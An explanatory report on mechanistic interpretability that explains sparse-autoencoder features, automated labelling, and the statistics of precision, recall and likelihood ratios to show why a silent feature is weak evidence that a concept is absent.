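# Does a feature's absence show that a concept is absent? Testing claims about what neural networks represent

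## Features, concepts and how labels are given

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers pick out parts of a network, such as a single neuron or a pattern across many neurons, and give each part a short description, such as "Arabic script", "errors in code" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". The part is called a feature, the property it seems to track is a concept, and the description is a label. A researcher can then run a text through a language model, list the labelled features that become active, and learn something about what the model represents about the text. If a feature labelled "deception" stays inactive, one might also conclude that the model is not representing deception on that input. How reliable this conclusion is depends on how the features were found and what evidence supports their labels.

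### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, and the model uses the result to output a probability for every possible next token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. An activation is the value that one of these internal quantities takes on a particular input, or a whole vector of such values. A neuron is a single unit of the MLP that applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary from token to token.

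The residual stream is the vector that each token carries from the first layer to the last. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output to the stream without overwriting it, so at any point the stream holds contributions from every earlier layer. The forum post *Gears level mental models of transformer interpretability* describes the stream as both a channel between layers and a running total of their outputs.

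### Concepts as directions

The raw list of activations means little to a human reader. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found that each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions in the space of activations. On the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present:

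$$\mathbf{x} = a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_1$ is the direction of one concept and $a_1$ is how strongly that concept is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the best-known evidence for such directions, which comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". A neuron is a special case, the direction along one coordinate axis. The axes of the residual stream have no special standing, because one could apply any invertible linear map to the stream, undo it in the weights that read from the stream, and get a model with identical outputs. Examining the stream one coordinate at a time is therefore unlikely to reveal concepts, and researchers need another way to choose directions.

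The word "feature" has never had a settled meaning. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, as a property humans can understand, or as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the last, partly because a network may track things for which people have no words. Later papers mostly use "feature" for the unit found inside the network. This report does the same, and uses "concept" for the property.

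### Superposition

A network can store more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. This is called superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*.

Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were usually all present together, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the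 corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are absent, a readout along a neighbour's direction still gives about 0.31. This false signal is called interference. (Readouts along the two far corners give about −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero.) A threshold can remove interference, but it also removes or weakens genuine signals. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms, with a nonlinear decoder that suppresses small interference but also shrinks genuine values. Superposition therefore creates some risk of missing a weakly present concept, even before anyone has trained an interpretability tool.

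Whether a feature can be recovered also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues define superposition as the case where feature directions overlap but a single decoder of a stated class can still recover each feature within a stated tolerance. In their example, two features are stored in one dimension. As the features grow rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder applied to the same activations leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

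If directions outnumber neurons, many neurons must respond to several unrelated concepts. Such neurons are called polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found that one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They first tried to train models without superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. So they left the model unchanged and trained a second network to separate the concepts mixed in the model's neurons.

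### Sparse autoencoders

That second network is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes an activation vector from the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and many papers simply call latents features. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on the model Claude 3 Sonnet has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes how active latent *i* is on the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$:

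$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

The dot product measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points along the direction $\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$, and the bias $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ shifts the point at which the latent switches on. If the total is zero or less, the ReLU returns exactly zero. The latent is then silent; otherwise it fires. The decoder adds up the active latents to approximate the original vector:

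$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ is the direction that latent *i* contributes, and $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert_2\right]$$

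The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and its approximation. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents and so favors using few of them. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length of each decoder vector because training could otherwise make the penalty tiny by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, without changing the reconstruction.

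Nothing in this loss refers to a human concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular structure is a separate matter. If activating a latent would reduce the reconstruction error by less than it would increase the sparsity penalty, the loss is lower when the latent stays at zero, whether or not the text contains the concept that the latent is later labelled with.

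Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% that no latent captured. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

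### From strongest examples to a label

An SAE produces numbered latents without names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect passages on which the latent fires, usually those where it fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. A person can do this for a few dozen latents, but labeling millions requires a language model.

The automated method goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of some text. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored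 poorly. Explanations of SAE latents tend to do better. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents' activations markedly easier to predict from their explanations.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper, open-source version of automated labelling. They recorded latent activations over 10 million tokens. For each latent, they showed a language model 40 activating passages, each 32 tokens long, and asked for a short description. Labels written from only the most strongly activating passages were concise and fitted those passages well, but often missed other text that activated the latent. Labels written from a broader sample covered more but were sometimes too vague to mean much.

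Three scores are now common:

- *Simulation* is the original method. A language model predicts the activation on every token from the label, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values.
- *Detection* asks a language model to sort whole passages into those that activate the latent and those that do not, given only the label.
- *Fuzzing* works on single tokens. The language model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fall where the latent is active.

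Detection and fuzzing, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, include passages on which the latent does not fire, but they are a weak check for missed cases because these passages are normally drawn at random from ordinary text. Suppose two passages in every 10,000 concern some concept, and the latent fires on only one of the two. The latent misses half of all cases, yet a random draw of 100 passages on which it does not fire has only about a 1% chance of including a missed one. The label will therefore almost always score as if the latent missed nothing.

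The scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the SAE's design did. The random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on one small model, against less than 7% for the SAE's design. A good score on one run is modest evidence that a label fits. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every feature description as a hypothesis, and rate a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weakly supported.

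### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known labelled feature is 34M/31164353, a latent in the largest of the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained. Its label, "Golden Gate Bridge", is fairly obvious from the examples that activate it most strongly. These include a mention of the park next to the bridge, a plan to see the bridge before sunset, and a passage about another structure that people compare to it.

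Templeton and colleagues then tried to show that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, which they call specificity, and that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. To test specificity, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activating examples from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies it). When the feature was strongly active, the ratings were high and essentially all of the text referred to the bridge, but when it was weakly active, the text was often about other bridges, monuments or tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post responding to the work, argues that a name taken from the strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden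 Gate Bridge. This objection is weaker if only activations above a high threshold count as detections, rather than every nonzero activation, but a high threshold will also discard any real mentions of the bridge that activate the feature weakly.

When they fixed the feature at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Neither result shows how often the feature misses the concept. Claude 3 Opus rated only examples on which the feature had fired, so its ratings concern the feature's precision and don't measure its recall. A feature that fired on a random half of all passages about the bridge would have received the same ratings. The intervention switched the feature on in contexts where it was off, which shows the effects of the feature's activity but not when the feature fires on its own.

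Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had found it harder to quantify how reliably a feature fires on text that matches its label, because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias and because a feature may track something narrower than its label suggests. Instead, they did a spot check using the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, and found that the bridge feature was the most active of all features on average. This is encouraging, but an encyclopaedia's definition is a very central example, so the result is little evidence that the feature fires on passing mentions or indirect descriptions. The year before, Bricken and colleagues had included this kind of sensitivity among the claims they set out to establish, which they could do because they had chosen concepts such as Arabic script, which a program can recognise from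 the characters alone. No such program exists for most concepts of interest, including deception. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) illustrate the general difficulty with a feature for harmful requests, noting that reading the texts that activate it cannot establish that it activates on all harmful requests.

### Linear probes

Researchers can also use an older approach, in which they choose a concept and look for components of the network that match it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this concept-based work with reverse engineering, in which researchers split a network into components and then work out what each one does. SAEs belong to reverse engineering. The standard concept-based tool is the linear probe, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces to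 Alain and Bengio in 2016. To train a probe, a researcher gathers texts with and without the concept, records the model's activations $\mathbf{x}$ on each, and fits a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ so that $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$ is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Bürger and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier to separate a model's activations on true statements from its activations on false ones. With some preprocessing, the classifier judged new, unambiguous statements with 94% accuracy using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

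Because the researcher has labelled examples of the concept from the start, it is easy to count a probe's misses on new examples. This makes probes useful for checking SAE latents. If a probe finds the concept in activations where a latent does not fire, the information was there and the latent missed it. However, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) cites a warning from Hewitt and Liang that a probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting spurious correlations, so accuracy alone does not prove that the model represents the concept. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is available in the activations. Whether the model uses it is a causal question, so Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature, well below claims based on interventions.

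## What a silent feature can and cannot tell us

The high ratings for the Golden Gate Bridge feature support the claim that the concept is present whenever the feature fires, at least when it fires strongly. But the concept could still often be present when the feature is silent. We can conclude from a silent feature that the concept is absent only if the converse also holds, meaning that the feature fires whenever the concept is present. Few real features meet either condition without exceptions, so in practice it matters how often each condition fails.

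### Counting hits and misses

The table shows the number of passages on which a hypothetical feature fires or is silent, split by whether the concept is present. Of the 1,000,000 passages, 10,000 contain the concept.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 2,850 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Feature silent | 7,150 | 989,850 | 997,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

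Four rates follow from it, and they differ in what they divide by:

- *Precision* is the probability that the concept is present given that the feature fires: 2,850 / 3,000 = 95%.
- *Recall* is the probability that the feature fires given that the concept is present: 2,850 / 10,000 = 28.5%.
- The *false positive rate* is the probability that the feature fires given that the concept is absent: 150 / 990,000, or about 0.015%.
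- *Negative predictive value* is the probability that the concept is absent given that the feature is silent: 989,850 / 997,000, or about 99.3%.

Recall depends on both the feature and its label. Tian and colleagues point out that when a feature is silent on text that fits its label, the feature may be unreliable or the label may be too broad.

The names of these rates often cause confusion. Medical statisticians use "sensitivity" for recall and "specificity" for the probability that a test is negative when the condition is absent, which is one minus the false positive rate. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson also use "sensitivity" for recall but, like Templeton and colleagues, use "specificity" for precision. The invented feature's specificity is 99.985% in the statisticians' sense and 95% in Anthropic's. If only one passage in 10,000 contained the concept,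 the first figure would stay at 99.985% while the second fell to about 16%.

### How much silence changes the odds

The feature's silence is weak evidence that the concept is absent, even with a negative predictive value of 99.3%, because 99% of the passages lack the concept to begin with. Silence lowers the probability of the concept from 1% to 7,150 / 997,000, or 0.72%. A dead latent, which never fires, would have a negative predictive value of 99%.

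The same problem arises in medical testing. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) discusses a physical examination for a type of shoulder injury. The examination detects 66% of injuries and correctly clears only 36% of uninjured shoulders, so it is close to worthless. Yet if 6% of patients have the injury, its negative predictive value is 94%, about the same accuracy as telling every patient that they are uninjured.

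A better measure compares the odds of the concept before and after observing silence. The proportion of all passages that contain the concept and leave the feature silent is P(concept) × (1 − recall). The proportion that lack the concept and leave the feature silent is P(no concept) × (1 − false positive rate). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of the concept given silence:

$$\frac{P(\text{concept}\mid\text{silent})}{P(\text{no concept}\mid\text{silent})} = \frac{P(\text{concept})}{P(\text{no concept})} \times \frac{1-\text{recall}}{1-\text{false positive rate}}$$

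Silence therefore multiplies the odds that the concept is present by (1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate), which statisticians call the negative likelihood ratio. For the invented feature this is 0.715 / 0.99985, or about 0.72. A ratio of 1 would mean that silence carried no information. By the conventional benchmarks that Baeyens and colleagues cite, a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence of absence, 0.1 to 0.2 is moderate and 0.2 to 0.5 is weak, so 0.72 does not count as even weak evidence. When false positives are very rare, the ratio is almost exactly 1 − recall, so silence is strong evidence by these benchmarks only if recall exceeds about 90%, however high the precision.

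The rule also works when a researcher already has some reason to suspect that the concept is present. Suppose the researcher picks a suspicious transcript and, before looking at the feature, gives the concept a 50% probability, or odds of 1 to 1. If the feature is silent, the odds fall to about 0.72 to 1, or a probability of 42%. The table below shows the effect of the same feature on four starting probabilities.

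| Probability before looking at the feature | After silence | After firing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 7.4% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 0.72% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.0072% | 16% |

The column for firing shows how much precision depends on the base rate, which is how common the concept is in the text examined. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are correct, but the same defence is correct only 0.9% of the time if 0.01% are attacks.

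So precision and negative predictive value measured on one body of text are poor guides to their values in another where the concept is more or less common. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for a given cutoff, but notes that the population's make-up can shift them indirectly. Baeyens and colleagues describe one such effect, spectrum bias, in which a study that leaves out mild and borderline cases overestimates a test's accuracy. A researcher who measures a deception feature's recall on blatant lies will probably overestimate its recall on subtle ones.

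Seven independent silences from the invented feature would be strong evidence, because they would multiply the odds by 0.715 seven times, or by just under 0.1 in total. But silences on seven passages from the same document are unlikely to be independent. If the feature misses sarcastic remarks in general, for example, it will miss all seven for the same reason, and the last six silences will add almost no evidence.

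### What counts as firing, and what counts as a case

All of these figures depend on the threshold for counting a feature as firing. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data with known features, counts a latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero. Researchers often prefer a higher threshold because strong activations tend to fit the label better. Suppose that with a higher threshold the invented feature fires on only 1,000 passages, 990 of which contain the concept. Precision rises to 99%, but recall falls to 9.9%, and silence becomes nearly uninformative because it now multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.90.

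A linear probe allows the opposite choice, since researchers can set its threshold as low as they like. Suppose a probe has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 10%. If 1% of passages contain the concept, only about 9% of the probe's detections are correct, so a detection is weak evidence that the concept is present. But when the probe is silent, the odds that the concept is present are multiplied by 0.056, which lowers a probability of 50% to about 5%. Researchers have less freedom to lower the threshold of an SAE latent, because the ReLU has already set every value below the latent's own cutoff to zero.

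Deciding whether a concept is present also requires a threshold. Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude rate how relevant a concept was to each piece of text from 0 to 10, and counted the concept as present at 9 or above. One feature they examined fired on every piece of text that met this threshold for popular tourist attractions, but not on every piece that met a lower one.

They used 128-token snippets as the unit and counted a feature as firing if it was active anywhere in the snippet. Measuring recall per token instead can change the result several-fold. Suppose each of the 10,000 passages with the concept has 20 tokens that concern it, and the invented feature fires on four of these in each of the 2,850 passages it detects. Recall is then 28.5% per passage but only 5.7% per token. Both figures are correct, but a researcher who sees the feature silent on one token and quotes the per-passage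 recall will overstate the evidence that the concept is absent. Longer units also raise the false-positive rate. If a feature fires wrongly on one token in 100,000, scattered at random, it will fire wrongly on about 0.13% of 128-token snippets and about 2% of 2,000-token documents.

### Three things "absent" can mean

So far, "the concept is present" has meant that it is present in the text, as judged by a person or a model reading it. Researchers often want to know instead whether the activations of the model they are studying contain information about the concept, and whether that model uses the information to produce its output. These are separate questions. For example, a customer review that begins "Lovely, another three-hour delay" is plainly sarcastic, but if a feature labelled "sarcasm" stays silent on it, we still have to find out whether the activations contain information about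 the sarcasm and whether the model uses it.

The concepts a model represents can differ from those in the text. A weak model may fail to represent sarcasm that is present in the text. Conversely, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas may represent Texas on the way to its answer, even though the prompt never mentions Texas. If a "Texas" feature fired on that prompt, a count based on the text alone would record a false positive.

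Researchers use the word "represent" in different ways. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes Harding's proposed criterion, on which a system represents a property for some task only if it uses the information to perform that task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the word more loosely, for whatever can be decoded from the activations, and treat the claim that the model uses this information as a further one that needs its own evidence. The looser sense is more convenient here because a probe can test it directly.

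A researcher can narrow down why the feature does not activate on the review by using a probe for sarcasm and examining the model's behaviour.

| Probe | Model's behaviour | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects sarcasm | Treats the review as a complaint | The model represents the sarcasm and may well use it; the feature missed it |
| Detects sarcasm | Treats the review as praise | The model has the information but does not use it for this task; the feature missed it |
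| Detects nothing | Treats the review as a complaint | The information is in another place or form, or the model relied on a different cue |
| Detects nothing | Treats the review as praise | The model probably does not represent the sarcasm |

These readings are provisional. The word "delay" suggests that the customer is unhappy, so a correct response doesn't show that the model detected the sarcasm. A better test compares reviews that share the same complaint words and differ only in whether the praise is sincere. The bottom row depends on how good the probe is, since the odds rule for a silent feature also applies to a silent probe. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that a probe's performance depends on the chosen classifier and dataset as well as on the model. A linear probe can also fail because the model encodes the information nonlinearly, so *A Survey on the Linear Representation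 Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear decoder can extract it.

There is good evidence that a model may not use information that a probe can read. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to find a single digit of a number *N* written in base *B*, at position *D* counted from the right. The textbook method divides *N* by $B^D$, rounds down, and takes the remainder after division by *B*. The models answered correctly for 99.83% of number and base combinations that they had not seen in training. Linear probes on the activations at the token for *D* explained 100% of the variance in $B^D$ and 96% of the variance in $N/B^D$, which are intermediate values in the textbook method. It looked as though the models had learned that method.

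Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from that token. While a model worked on one problem, they replaced the information flowing from the token for *D* to the output with the corresponding information from another problem. If the output relied on $N/B^D$ from this token, substituting a problem with a different *N* or *B* should have changed the answer, but it never did. Substituting a problem with a different *D* changed the answer to that of the other problem 99.84% of the time. This suggests that the output used only the digit position from the token, even though the token also held the quotient. The result covers a single route through a small model. The quotient could in principle reach the output another way, although a wider search of the models' connections found little sign of this. Earlier, the probes had also been able to recover much of the same information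 from the networks before any training, which hinted that the probes overstated what the networks had learned.

Language models show a similar gap between what a probe can read and what matters for the output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the predictions depended on that property.

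A silent feature can also contribute to the computation. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in image classifiers that respond to the absence of a concept. A neuron for Irish setters can receive positive input from setter-like features and negative input from a feature for the snouts of other breeds. When the snout feature is silent, that negative input disappears, so the silence contributes to the classification. The ReLU hides how strongly a neuron is suppressed, because it turns all negative values into zero. A neuron has zero activation whether its total input is −0.1 because nothing relevant appears in the image or −8 because some concept is strongly suppressing it. Hesse and colleagues therefore look at values before the ReLU and search for inputs that minimize them.

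### Silent features and failed searches

A researcher can measure the recall of a silent feature. If a search turns up no feature for the concept, there is no recall to measure, and the researcher needs to know how often such a search succeeds for concepts that the model does represent.

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all of London's boroughs, but researchers could find features for only about 60% of them in the SAE that contains the Golden Gate Bridge feature. If that rate were typical, and searches never found features for concepts the model lacked, a failed search would multiply the odds that the model represents a concept by roughly 0.4. This would lower a probability of 50% to about 29%, so a failed search would be only weak evidence of absence. The success rate is probably much lower for rarer concepts. Chris Olah, in the same Anthropic update as Turner, Jermyn and Batson, observed that the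 SAE had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also knew about individual coffee shops there. Olah took this to suggest that the model has at least a hundred times more features than the SAE had found.

Artificial data allow a stricter check, because the researchers know every true feature. In the more realistic of two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. If a dictionary contains only 9% of the true features, failing to find a concept in it is very weak evidence that the concept is absent. Recovery rates in a real language model could be higher or lower, but the test shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well and still miss most of the features.

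Lamsiyah and colleagues list several reasons why a search might fail even though the model has the information. The researcher may have looked at the wrong activations, the dictionary's design may not suit the concept, the SAE's training data may have contained too few examples, or the encoder may have failed to switch on the right latents. The concept may also have no latent of its own. A latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State could jointly pick out New York City, and a search for a "New York City" latent would find nothing. For the same reason, Turner, Jermyn and Batson caution against using a single feature's sensitivity to judge how well an SAE captures a concept. When a search fails, training a probe on labelled examples is a sensible next step, because the probe can combine information from every direction in the activations, whether or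 not the dictionary has a latent for the concept.

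## Measuring how often a feature misses its concept

To measure a feature's recall, a researcher needs cases of the concept found without using the feature. Such cases are hard to collect when the concept is rare or vague. Researchers have tried writing a program that recognises the concept, searching ordinary text for it, asking a language model to write examples, and building artificial data in which they know every feature.

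A feature's inactivity becomes strong evidence that its concept is absent when recall exceeds roughly 90%. Whatever the source of the test cases, showing that recall is above 90% at the usual 95% confidence takes at least 29 independent cases without a miss, or 46 with one miss. A feature with a recall of exactly 90% has just under a 5% chance of detecting all 29.

### Concepts that a program can recognise

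Bricken and colleagues chose concepts defined by their characters: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. For each concept they wrote a program that scores a string *s* by how much more likely it is under the concept than in the training text as a whole:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{concept})}{P(s)}$$

They then compared the program's output with the feature's activations. For Arabic script, the correlation across 40 million tokens was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.80 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64.

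A correlation merges precision and recall into one number. If the feature and the program both give yes-or-no answers and the concept is rare, the correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall. A correlation of 0.74 would then fit a precision and recall of 74% each, but also a precision of 95% with a recall of only 58%. (Bricken and colleagues used graded activations, so this is a rough guide to their figures.)

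The individual disagreements are more informative. The Arabic feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", but another feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. When a character took up two tokens, the Arabic feature fired only on the second. The DNA feature sometimes missed the first few tokens of a sequence. Other disagreements came from errors in the programs. The DNA program rejected sequences that contained spaces, and the base64 program accepted hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE had a separate feature. The low correlation for base64 therefore probably understates how well the feature works.

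*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal attempt to extend this approach to features that had not been chosen for being easy to define. Language models turned a subset of feature descriptions into regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. About half of the patterns agreed almost perfectly with the features' activations, with an F1 score above 99.5 out of 100. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is high only if both are.) The other half were too broad to varying degrees, so they matched text on which the feature did not fire. This can happen if, for example, a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the sampled text contains "Tom" only in that context, the label will probably just be "Tom", and testing it on similar text will not reveal the error. The approach also works only for labels about wording,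 since regular expressions cannot recognise concepts such as sarcasm.

Exact ground truth can also show whether automated scores detect misses. Researchers know which amino acid sits at each position in a protein, so they can compute a latent's true recall for an amino acid. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this to test a language-model judge that picks out the odd one among several short stretches of protein. Across 25 latents that each responded to one amino acid, the judge did better on latents with higher recall (a rank correlation of 0.77). But a simple rule with no information about where a latent did not activate showed almost the same pattern (0.72). Much of the correlation arose because latents with higher recall also looked more precise in the examples shown. A good score from such a judge is therefore little evidence that anyone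 has checked for misses.

### Searching ordinary text

For concepts that no program can recognise, Turner, Jermyn and Batson at Anthropic used Claude to judge relevance. They tested four features that Templeton and colleagues had presented as examples, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of ordinary text for relevance to each concept, and the researchers counted how many of the snippets rated 9 or 10 activated the matching feature.

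The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to yield enough snippets. The other three concepts were brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, and their features did not fire on most of the relevant snippets. One snippet explained why axons, the long fibres of nerve cells, do not grow through scar tissue. Claude rated it 10 out of 10 for neuroscience, but the brain science feature did not fire on any of its tokens. The tourist attractions feature also did not fire on any token of a narrator's description of the temple of Angkor Wat.

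Turner, Jermyn and Batson then ranked every feature in the dictionary by how many of the relevant snippets activated it. The three example features ranked somewhere in the top 0.1% to 10%, but nearly all the features in a dictionary are unrelated to any given concept, so this is less impressive than it sounds. The top-ranked features were not good replacements either. The one that activated on the most neuroscience snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not they concerned the brain, and the researchers could not interpret the one that activated on the most transit snippets. The best of the three, labelled 1M/11480, responded to the history of tourist attractions. As mentioned earlier, it activated on every snippet rated 9 or above, but it was selected from a very large number of candidates using these same snippets, so its recall on new text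 could be lower.

Errors by the judge can make recall look too low, especially for rare concepts. If 160 of the 160,000 snippets contain a concept, and the judge wrongly accepts just 0.1% of the others, about half of the accepted snippets will be irrelevant. A perfect feature would then appear to have a recall of 50%. Such errors are unlikely to explain most of the misses here, because different versions of Claude gave similar ratings, human spot checks were reassuring, and the published misses are plainly on topic. A more serious worry is that the labels were too broad. The judge looked for "discussions of neuroscience and related academic research on brains or minds", and the feature may track something narrower.

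Other features fired in some of the gaps. One tended to fire very close to the word "brain", often where the main brain science feature did not. But even with such features included, Turner, Jermyn and Batson could not account for all the clear instances of a concept.

Researchers can also measure the recall of a whole group of latents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for an agent that plays a puzzle game, using known properties of the game as the concepts. For each concept, it selects every latent whose precision exceeds a threshold and counts the concept as detected if any of them fires. Recall stayed high even when the threshold was strict. But each latent can add its own false positives, so the group can be less precise than any of its members. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches concepts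 that people have marked in images to single latents or small groups. Recall is much easier to measure in a game or an annotated set of images than in open-ended text, where someone must first find the cases where the concept is present.

### Writing text to fit the label

A language model can also write the cases, which solves the problem of rarity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2. They drew 300 neurons at random from the model's best-explained neurons, those whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on each sentence. To measure precision, they also collected text on which the neuron fired and had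 GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the label.

The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels (recall), and 50% of the text on which they fired fitted the label (precision). Huang, Geiger and colleagues swap these two terms, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will fire. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". One labelled as responding to four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003, and one labelled as responding to colour words did not fire on "magenta".

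The simulation score did not reveal this, and its correlation with F1 among these 300 neurons was −0.1. The score used the five passages that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. As with detection and fuzzing, such passages seldom include a missed case.

These results concern neurons, which are usually polysemantic, so they are weak evidence about the recall of SAE latents. But researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE features had similar misses, often firing on one prompt but not on another that seemed to fit the label equally well. For example, a "flower" feature might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

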